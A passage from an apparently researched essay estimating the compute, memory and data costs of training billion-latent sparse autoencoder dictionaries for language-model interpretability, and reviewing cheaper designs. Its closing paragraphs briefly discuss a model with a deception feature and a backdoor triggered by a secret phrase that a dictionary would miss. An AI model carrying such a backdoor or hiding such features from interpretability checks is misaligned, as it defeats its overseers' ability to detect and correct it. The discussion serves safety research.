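The OpenAI dictionary had the least data per latent, and OpenAI lacked the compute to train it until its error levelled off. Both extrapolations start from this run, so they are probably too low for a fully trained dictionary. If a billion-latent dictionary needed as much data per latent as the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had, training it would take 15 trillion tokens, the same size as the training corpus assumed in the earlier Zipf calculations.

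### A billion latents at one layer

Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens gives the compute needed for one dictionary. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI and xAI have not published their own figures.

| Method | Training tokens | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
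|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update active latents only | 570 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 times | 2% |
| Update active latents only | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times | 10% |
| Update everything | 570 billion | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times | 14% |
| Update everything | 2.4 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 14 times | 57% |

Training a billion-latent dictionary for one layer would take between half and 14 times the compute used to train GPT-4. In all four cases, it would take less compute than training Grok 4.

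Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs at half its maximum speed and rents for $2 an hour. The cheapest case then takes about 6 million chip-hours, or $13 million, and the most expensive takes about 160 million, or $320 million. Each figure covers a single successful run. In practice, researchers train several versions to find good settings, and Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries at about five levels of sparsity for most combinations of layer and size.

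The same formula applies to the dictionary OpenAI actually trained, which had 16.8 million latents and saw 40 billion tokens. Updating every latent on every token would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of GPT-4's estimated training compute. OpenAI skipped the inactive latents, so the true figure was probably closer to 0.07%. A run many times the size would still have taken less compute than training GPT-4, so the shortage that kept OpenAI from training the dictionary for longer came from how much compute the project was allotted.

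Going from that dictionary to a billion latents increases compute far more than 60-fold, because the number of tokens rises as well. Under OpenAI's rule, compute grows as n^1.65, so the larger dictionary takes about 850 times as much. If data has to grow in proportion to n, compute grows as n², and the larger dictionary takes about 3,600 times as much.

Dead latents raise the cost, because capturing a one-in-a-billion concept takes a billion live latents. At OpenAI's rate of 7% dead latents, the dictionary would need about 1.1 billion latents in total. At the 65% rate of Sonnet's largest dictionary, it would need 2.9 billion, and the cost would be six to eight times higher than in the table.

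### Every layer

Anthropic's claim was about all the layers. If each of 80 layers got its own billion-latent dictionary, every cost in the table would be 80 times higher:

| Method | Training tokens | FLOP for 80 layers | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update active latents only | 570 billion | 9 × 10²⁶ | 46 times | 1.8 times |
| Update active latents only | 2.4 trillion | 4 × 10²⁷ | 190 times | 8 times |
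| Update everything | 570 billion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 270 times | 11 times |
| Update everything | 2.4 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1,100 times | 46 times |

With separate dictionaries, the claim holds for both models in every case. At the same H100 prices, the total cost would be between $1 billion and $25 billion.

Anthropic did not say that Sonnet has a billion features, so it is also worth asking how large the dictionaries could get before they cost more than the model. Take an ordinary transformer with 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and about 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of the estimate for GPT-4. The dictionaries would cost as much as this model at the following sizes:

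| Method and token rule | Latents per layer, if all 80 layers have a dictionary | Latents, if only one layer has a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Update everything, tokens in proportion to n | 20 million | 180 million |
| Update everything, tokens as n^0.65 | 21 million | 300 million |
| Update active latents only, tokens in proportion to n | 50 million | 440 million |
| Update active latents only, tokens as n^0.65 | 62 million | 890 million |

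The largest dictionary trained on Sonnet had 34 million latents. If Sonnet resembled this model, training a dictionary of that size for every layer would take 0.4 to 2.8 times as much compute as training the model. If Templeton and colleagues were right that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, a full set would require far larger dictionaries than any in the middle column, and much more compute than training the model.

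The weakest assumption in the claim is that every layer needs its own full dictionary. Many features should persist in the residual stream from one layer to the next. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google (2025) first assembled multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. They found that latents from different layers often represented more or less the same concept, and had to exclude those too similar to latents from earlier layers.

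If a single billion-latent dictionary could serve the whole model, only the compute for one layer would matter. Even the lowest one-layer figure, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is slightly more than the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the ordinary transformer, so Anthropic's claim would still narrowly hold for a model of that size. It would not hold for a model that took as much compute as Grok 4.

In the cross-layer dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so it needs a separate decoder column for each layer it writes to. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute if the code updates every parameter. Using a version of Gao's method for skipping inactive latents, they made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This did not reduce the number of parameters, and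 they had to spread the decoder across many chips.

### Larger models and relative cost

It would matter a great deal for the future of this approach if the cost of a dictionary, relative to the model, rose as models grew. The ratio follows from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. If the dictionary updates everything, then

dictionary cost / model cost = (dictionary parameters / model parameters) × (dictionary tokens / model tokens)

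and skipping inactive latents divides the result by about six. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count.

Suppose a new model is twice as wide as an old one and has the same number of layers and the same training text. It has four times as many parameters, so it costs four times as much to train. What happens to the dictionaries depends on how many more latents they need:

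| Latents needed in the wider model | Dictionary cost, tokens as n^0.65 | Dictionary cost, tokens in proportion to n | Cost relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 2 times | 2 times | half as high |
| Twice as many (in proportion to width) | 6 times | 8 times | 1.6 to 2 times as high |
| Four times as many (in proportion to parameters) | 20 times | 32 times | 5 to 8 times as high |

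The relative cost of a dictionary stays level only if doubling the width increases the number of latents by 41% to 52%. If the number grows faster, the relative cost rises.

Nobody has measured how the number of features changes with model size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which rules out the first row if the aim is a fixed error. If memory limits the number of features, as in the estimates from parameters, the last row could apply. Wider models usually also train on more text, which raises their own training cost and so lowers the relative cost of the dictionary. On balance, the relative cost seems more likely to rise with model size, but it could fall.

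Training a dictionary takes more compute relative to training the model when the model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, uses about 32 billion of them per token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dictionary is trained on the residual stream, which has a width of 7,168 in Kimi K2, so the model's idle parameters don't reduce the dictionary's compute. Training a dictionary with a billion latents at one layer would take between 8 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3 to 70 times as much as training the model.

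### Memory

The 20 trillion parameters of a billion-latent dictionary take 80 terabytes at four bytes each, which would fill the memory of 1,000 80-gigabyte chips. Training needs more memory because Adam, the method that both OpenAI and Google used to update the weights, normally keeps two running averages for every parameter. OpenAI also kept a smoothed copy of the weights. The parameters, running averages and smoothed copy together take 320 terabytes, or 4,000 chips.

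The scores can take even more space. OpenAI processed 131,072 tokens at a time in most of its experiments, and every token has a score for every latent. With a billion latents, one batch would have 131 trillion scores, or about 520 terabytes at four bytes each. OpenAI split its 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts. If GPT-4 has a width of 10,000, each part held about 2.6 gigabytes of weights and 17 gigabytes of scores, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' remark that the scores made up much of the memory.

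With a smaller batch of 4,096 tokens, as Google used, the scores would fit in 16 terabytes. But Gao and colleagues said large batches were very important for limiting the time chips spend communicating. To find the k largest scores, the chips have to compare candidates from every part of the dictionary. At OpenAI's 33,000 latents per part, a billion latents would need about 30,000 parts.

A dictionary is hard to distribute across chips because it has only two layers. Gao and colleagues could not use the common methods for splitting up a language model, which rely on assigning its many layers to different chips. They estimated that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes, a slowdown that a FLOP count doesn't include.

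### Activation vectors

A dictionary also needs activation vectors to train on, and these take far more space than text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation vector at one layer takes about 8,000. In a model of width 10,000, at four bytes per number, each vector takes 40,000 bytes. Storing the vectors for one layer would take about 23 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) for 570 billion tokens, or 95 petabytes for 2.4 trillion. Storing them for 80 layers would take 1,800 to 7,600 petabytes.

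These numbers are large, but Google has already handled amounts in the range needed for a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) for Gemma Scope, with about 100 tebibytes for each set of 8 billion vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, which is more than one layer would need even with 2.4 trillion tokens.

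The alternative is to run the model again whenever a dictionary needs vectors. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing vectors for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them one more time. Storage made sense for them because they wanted to train dictionaries with many different settings on the same vectors. They noted that generating vectors as needed would be better if one knew the exact settings in advance or couldn't read from disk fast enough. Training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

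He and colleagues, at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions, generated the vectors as needed. They kept a copy of the language model on each chip, used it to fill a buffer with vectors, trained the dictionary on random selections from the buffer, and refilled the buffer when it was half empty. This let them train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Storing the vectors first would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of 500 megabytes per second. However, training dictionaries of different sizes at the same place in the model meant producing the same vectors again.

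For small dictionaries, most of the compute goes to running the model. One pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, while training a dictionary with 32,768 latents takes about 1.6 billion, even if it updates every parameter. This helps explain why storing activations was so attractive to Google. At a billion latents, training the dictionary takes far more compute than running the model. One pass through the 100-billion-parameter transformer would take about 200 billion FLOP per token, or 1% of the 20 trillion for the dictionary that needs the least compute.

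Running the model forwards takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, running it on 570 billion tokens to train the dictionary would add about 1.3% of its training compute, and 2.4 trillion would add about 5%. A single pass produces the vectors for every layer, so covering all 80 layers does not multiply this compute by 80. Storing the vectors would therefore save little in a billion-latent project unless the researchers expected to train many dictionaries on them.

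### What laboratories have spent

Gemma Scope, the largest project with a published compute figure, is a useful test of the whole calculation. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B version. At each layer, they took vectors from the residual stream and from the outputs of the layer's two main components. They released over 2,000 dictionaries, counting versions with different levels of sparsity separately, and each has at most a million latents.

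Gemma Scope reports using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement instead gave the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, consistent with the GPT-3 comparison.

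The formula gives nearly the same total. At 12nd FLOP per token, training one dictionary of each size at each place where Google trained one takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training each at about five levels of sparsity brings the total to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Since the formula closely matches Google's compute without any adjustment, it probably doesn't leave out a large source of compute, at least for dictionaries of up to a million latents.

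Even modest dictionaries take a lot of compute when they cover a whole model. Gemma Scope's largest had 1 million latents, a twelfth as many as were alive in Sonnet's largest. Google trained dictionaries of that size for only three layers of the 2B model and three of the 9B, and none for the 27B. The typical layer of Gemma 2 9B had dictionaries with 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Gemma Scope still took about a seventh of the compute used to train the 9B model.

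Later projects have mostly covered more models and layers rather than using more latents per dictionary. The billion-latent dictionary in the last row is hypothetical, and the parameter counts marked "at width 10,000" are calculated for that assumed width.

| Project | Model | Largest dictionary | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million latents | about 780 billion, at width 10,000 |
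| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-4 | 16.8 million | about 340 billion in the largest, at width 10,000 |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, up to 27B | 1 million | hundreds of billions |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | about 170 billion |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, up to 27B | 1 million | over 1 trillion |
| Hypothetical | Frontier model, one layer | 1 billion | 20 trillion |

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, two at each of 128 places in the model, one 8 times and the other 32 times the width of the vectors. Together they have about 21 million latents, but many probably represent the same things at neighbouring places, so this total isn't comparable with the 34 million in one Sonnet dictionary.

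Gemma Scope 2 covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer. They trained their largest, with about a million latents, only on the residual stream at four layers of each model. They also trained multi-layer dictionaries on those four layers, but trained dictionaries covering every layer at once only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. They described multi-layer dictionaries as needing much more compute than single-layer ones, even after they had reduced the compute required, and they started each from existing single-layer dictionaries to shorten training.

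*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested Qwen Scope, a 2026 suite that is smaller still. The six dictionaries in that test have 65,536 latents each and were made for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. There appears to be no public dictionary with tens of millions of latents for an open model of around a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, although anyone with enough chips could train one.

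In the least demanding case, with 570 billion tokens and updates only to active latents, training a billion-latent dictionary for one layer would take about 190 times the compute used for all of Gemma Scope. If every latent needed updating and the data had to grow in proportion to the number of latents, it would take nearly 5,000 times Gemma Scope's compute.

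## Ways to make dictionaries cheaper

Most proposals for making dictionaries cheaper cut the FLOP per token, and others store the parameters in fewer bits or look for fewer features. The number of training tokens is the hardest factor to reduce, because a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is equally rare however the dictionary is designed.

### Sending each token to a small dictionary

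An ordinary encoder scores every latent on every token, although only a few dozen end up active. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the dictionary into N small ones, which they call experts, and used only one of them per token:

1. A router, which is a small matrix with one row per expert, gives each expert a probability for the activation vector.
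2. The expert with the highest probability encodes the vector, keeps its k largest scores and rebuilds the vector from them.
3. The network multiplies the result by that expert's probability, so that training can adjust the router along with the experts.

An extra term in the loss pushes the router to send about the same number of tokens to every expert. For n latents in total and a width of d, the cost in FLOP per token is

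6 × (d × N + 2 × n × d / N)

The first term is the router, which is usually negligible. The second is the cost of an ordinary dictionary divided by N.

Mudide and colleagues tested the design on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. With 32 active latents, switch dictionaries often reached the same error as ordinary ones with about a tenth of the compute. A second test compared an ordinary dictionary of 24,576 latents with switch dictionaries that had two, four or eight experts of that size. All of them used about the same compute per token. The switch dictionaries rebuilt the vectors more accurately than the ordinary one, and their accuracy improved as experts were added.

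Switch dictionaries use their latents less efficiently than ordinary ones. Dividing a fixed total of 24,576 latents among 16 to 128 experts gave a higher error than an ordinary dictionary of that size. Since only one expert processes each token, a latent that is useful in many kinds of text needs a copy in several experts. Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a duplicate if its decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. Ordinary dictionaries had essentially no duplicates, while switch dictionaries had 5% to 10%. The design also did much worse outside the residual stream. On the output of the neurons in one early layer, the share of prediction loss that the dictionary recovered fell from 0.89 to 0.70.

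Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, got a less favourable result on the same layer of the same model. Their switch dictionary was no better than an ordinary one at equal compute, although it had 32 times as many latents. They attributed this to duplicated latents. The two teams' results may differ because each expert in this test had only 768 latents, compared with 24,576 in the equal-compute test by Mudide and colleagues. Copies of common latents take up a larger share of a small expert.

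Xu and colleagues' design lets two or more experts work on each token and picks the k largest scores across those experts. It also amplifies the differences between latents in the same expert. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier designs of this type. Most of the improvement came from using two active experts instead of one.

If routing worked at a billion latents, it would change the conclusion about compute. The table uses the formula above with a width of 10,000, 2.4 trillion tokens and a separate dictionary for each of 80 layers. The totals include the compute for running the language model, and the last column compares them with the compute for training the 100-billion-parameter transformer from the earlier example.

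| Experts | Latents in each | FLOP per token, one layer | Total compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary dictionary) | 1 billion | 120 trillion | 2,600 times |
| 128 | 7.8 million | 940 billion | 20 times |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 120 billion | 2.6 times |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 13 billion | 0.3 times |

Routing with a fixed number of experts only divides the FLOP per token by a constant, but if the number of experts grows with the dictionary, the FLOP per token can grow in proportion to √n instead of n. The number of experts that minimizes FLOP is N = √(2n), which for a billion latents is about 45,000 experts with 22,000 latents each. If every one of those experts needed its own copy of 10,000 latents for grammar and other common properties, the copies would fill almost half the dictionary, compared with 1% if there were 1,000 experts. Nobody has published a test anywhere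 near this scale, and the largest number of experts in either study was 256.

Routing also reduces the memory needed for scores, since each token needs scores for only one expert's latents. It doesn't reduce the dictionary's 20 trillion parameters or the number of tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens still appears 2,400 times in 2.4 trillion tokens, and if the router splits those passages evenly between two experts, each trains on only half of them.

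### Latents that share parts

Another way to reduce the computation needed for scoring is to build latents from shared parts. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged latents in groups. Each group has a few base parts and a few extension parts, and each pairing of a base part with an extension part is a latent. A latent can be active only if both of its parts are, and its score is the square root of the product of their scores.

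A group with 8 base parts and 16 extension parts has 128 latents, but the encoder computes only 24 dot products. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the method cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% and reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. Individual parts are often hard to interpret. One base part responded to the suffix "-like", geographical regions and spiritual ideas, and combining it with each of its four extensions gave four more specific latents.

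The tests used at most eight base parts per group, which limits the saving to a factor of eight. Larger groups could in principle make the number of dot products grow as √n, but every latent would then be a combination of a small number of parts, and it isn't clear that rare features can be built that way. Each latent also keeps its own decoder column, so at least half of the parameters remain. The encoder must still calculate and compare a score for every latent, though it no longer needs a dot product for each.

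*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that avoids scoring most latents. Each latent in an ordinary top-level dictionary has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when that latent is active and contributes one sublatent. For example, one top-level latent responded to the Bay Area and had a sublatent for Stanford.

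Hierarchical dictionaries suit the kind of splitting seen in Sonnet's San Francisco latents. On Gemma 2 2B, one with 64 sublatents per parent rebuilt the vectors about as well as an ordinary dictionary that took four times the compute. Muchane and colleagues also found that the hierarchical dictionary was less likely to learn separate latents for the same thing in different languages.

With 64 sublatents per parent, a dictionary of a billion sublatents would need about 16 million parents, almost exactly the number of latents in the dictionary OpenAI trained on GPT-4. Scoring would take about as much compute per token as it did for that dictionary. Because the sublatents work in an eight-dimensional space, the dictionary would have about 3 trillion parameters instead of 20 trillion. The saving would still be a constant factor unless sublatents had sublatents of their own.

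Each sublatent has only 16 numbers of its own to learn, compared with 20,000 for an ordinary latent at a width of 10,000. It might therefore need fewer examples, which would help with rare concepts, but this is a guess. The hierarchy would also have no place for a rare concept without a suitable parent. The advantages of a hierarchy may shrink as dictionaries grow. *Tree SAE* (2026) compared another hierarchical design with Matryoshka dictionaries, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The hierarchical design had a clear advantage on feature splitting at 6,000 latents, but this had mostly disappeared at 49,000.

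*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cuts the number of parameters most drastically. Each latent's direction has only a few nonzero entries, at random positions fixed before training, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, which has a width of 2,048, a dictionary with seven nonzero entries per latent recovered 84% as much prediction loss as an ordinary dictionary, with 293 times fewer decoder values. At a width of 10,000, a billion such latents would have 7 billion decoder values, few enough to fit on a single chip.

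That figure should be treated with caution, because even a poor dictionary scores high on recovered loss. Sparse latents may also miss features. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over all 2,048 entries, a latent with seven nonzero entries can have an overlap of at most 0.06 with it. Such a dictionary may rebuild activation vectors reasonably well without any single latent matching the feature, which makes it an efficient way to compress vectors but possibly a poor way to find or count features.

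### Fewer bits per number

Dictionaries usually store each number in 32 bits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested how far this can be reduced. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* compares eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the multiplications, and the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight. The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million training tokens.

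Storing the running averages in 8 bits made no measurable difference on an ordinary benchmark of 113 classification tasks, and only 4-bit storage clearly hurt the results. The results were different on a harsher test, in which Goodfire measured how well the dictionaries rebuilt the activation vector of each text's first token. Goodfire had left this token out of training because its vector is about 14 times as long as usual in Gemma.

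| What uses fewer bits | Error on the left-out tokens, compared with full precision |
|---|---|
| Multiplications, 8 bits | 0.98 to 1.05 times |
| Weights, 16 bits | 0.99 times |
| Weights and running averages, 16 bits | 1.2 times |
| Weights 16 bits, averages 8 bits with stochastic rounding | 2.1 times |
| Weights 16 bits, averages 8 bits | 23 times |
| Weights 16 bits, averages 4 bits | 24 times |

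The weights and the multiplications tolerate low precision well, but the running averages don't. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes survive on average, fixes most of this problem and adds about 1.6% to the training time. Low precision also caused problems for a type of dictionary in which each latent learns its own activation threshold. With identical settings, the full-precision version ended up with 17 active latents per token and the 8-bit version with 70, because rounding removed most of each update to the thresholds. Keeping only the thresholds' running averages in full precision largely fixed this, although Goodfire tested the fix in only one short run.

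Goodfire fit a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents on one H100 chip alongside the language model by using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages, and by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The run lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that a dictionary this large can be trained but not how good it would be. Goodfire measured quality up to 524,288 latents. At the measured speed, one chip would take about five weeks to train on 16 billion tokens, the number Google used for its million-latent dictionaries.

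For a billion latents, the weights and running averages take 240 terabytes at full precision. Goodfire's recipe would reduce that to 80 terabytes, which still requires the memory of 1,000 chips. Low precision lowers the cost of each step, but the cost still grows as fast with n, and training needs as many tokens. Low precision may also hurt rare concepts more than common ones, because a latent for a rare concept gets few updates, and the rounding that disrupted the thresholds could remove some of them. Neither of Goodfire's tests was designed to measure this, since the difficult tokens in its stress test were unusual for their long vectors rather than their subject matter.

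### Dictionaries for one subject

Training a dictionary on a single subject reduces both the tokens and the latents needed to find a rare concept in that subject. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text, and only in texts on one subject, which make up a thousandth of the total. Within those texts, it occurs once in a million tokens. By the Sonnet rule, a dictionary trained on them needs about a million alive latents to have an even chance of including the concept.

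If the data needed grows in proportion to n, the number of tokens also falls by a factor of 1,000, from 2.4 trillion to 2.4 billion. Compute for the dictionary therefore falls by a factor of a million, to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one layer. That is less than running the language model on the same text would take.

This assumes that the dictionary's own training text sets the threshold, which Templeton and colleagues could not confirm. If the model has no feature for the concept, changing the text will not produce one. The clinical dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and the results of Peng and colleagues make the assumption plausible.

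An informal study posted on a forum compared three ways to use a collection of textbooks on one subject, such as college maths or high-school biology. All three were tried on Gemma 2B, a small Google model:

- Continue training an existing general dictionary on the textbooks.
- Train a new, smaller dictionary on the textbooks from scratch.
- Train a smaller dictionary on the errors that the general dictionary makes on the textbooks, and use the two together.

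The first two methods were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions. But training the general dictionary further hardly changed its encoder, so its latents kept their old meanings and the method found nothing new. The third method found latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. Two people rated 100 latents each from the second and third methods without knowing which was which, and tended to judge those from the third as more specific to the subject.

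The study used only one model, and each collection had between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens comes up at most about ten times in a collection of that size. Specialised text raises the frequency of rare concepts, but there still has to be enough of it to train a dictionary.

*Decoding Dark Matter*, by Muhamed and colleagues, proposed specialised dictionaries. To get enough text to train them, the researchers started from a small set of examples and used a search system to find similar passages in a larger collection. They also changed the training objective to give more weight to the tokens that the dictionary rebuilds worst, so that common patterns would not dominate. In one test on short biographies, they used a specialised dictionary to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions, which raised its accuracy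 on the group it handled worst by 12.5%.

Training a small dictionary on text about a single subject is by far the cheapest of the options for finding that subject's features. Covering every subject this way would bring back much of the original cost, since a thousand subjects at a million latents each is again a billion latents. The total might still be lower because each token would train only one small dictionary. The result would be a switch dictionary in which people, rather than a router, sort the text.

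### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

Researchers may be able to answer some questions about a model without a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, among the model's ordinary neurons. Earlier work had mostly avoided neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

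The method estimates how much each neuron contributed to an output by running the model forwards once, then working backwards through a simplified version of it. It keeps the highest-scoring neurons, replaces the others with their average values, and checks whether the model behaves as before. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". Circuits made of dictionary latents needed about the same number of latents.

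Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the vector that a layer's neurons jointly write to the residual stream. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. One "say a capital" neuron could by itself switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

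The method requires no training, so the compute it uses doesn't grow with n. Rare concepts don't require a larger dataset either, because the researcher supplies text that contains them. But the method explains one behaviour at a time and produces no list of features. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The tests also concern common knowledge, and nobody knows whether circuits for obscure features would be as small or as readable as the one for state capitals. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons of this kind, so if it has hundreds of millions of features, most neurons must help represent many of them.

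### Whether anyone needs all the features

The cheaper methods that look for fewer features make sense only if a complete dictionary isn't necessary. Many researchers have assumed that it is. Mudide and colleagues, for example, start from the goal of identifying all the features in frontier models and conclude that dictionaries will have to become very large. The case for a complete dictionary is strongest in safety work. Researchers may not know in advance what a dangerous feature looks like, so they can't choose a subject that will contain it. And if a dictionary has no latent for deceiving the user, that is evidence that the model lacks the feature only if the dictionary is complete enough that it would have included it.

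Rare features may also matter more than one would expect from their frequency. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would come up about a thousand times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day.

Some researchers doubt that finding every feature is useful or even well defined. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gives a unique and complete set. Muchane and colleagues warn that adding latents can produce very specialised ones that are not generally useful. Arora and colleagues argue that dictionaries may rest on false assumptions about features, and recommend first explaining as much as possible with neurons. In Goodfire's tests, going from 32,768 to 524,288 latents made no measurable difference on the 113 classification tasks. A simple classifier that read the raw activation vectors scored 0.93, compared with about 0.78 for the dictionaries. These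 tasks test known properties, though, so they give little evidence about the unknown ones that worry researchers who want a complete set.

The disagreement depends partly on what researchers want to know. They need only the features active on a given text to explain why a model gave a particular answer. To show that a model has no dangerous features, they need nearly all of its features, and the error that remains in every dictionary would still leave some doubt.

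Even a very large general dictionary might not be enough for that second purpose, because a dictionary can only learn features that are active somewhere in its training text. If someone had trained a model to misbehave after a secret phrase, and the phrase never appeared in that text, a dictionary with a billion latents would be no more likely to include the feature for the phrase than one with a million.
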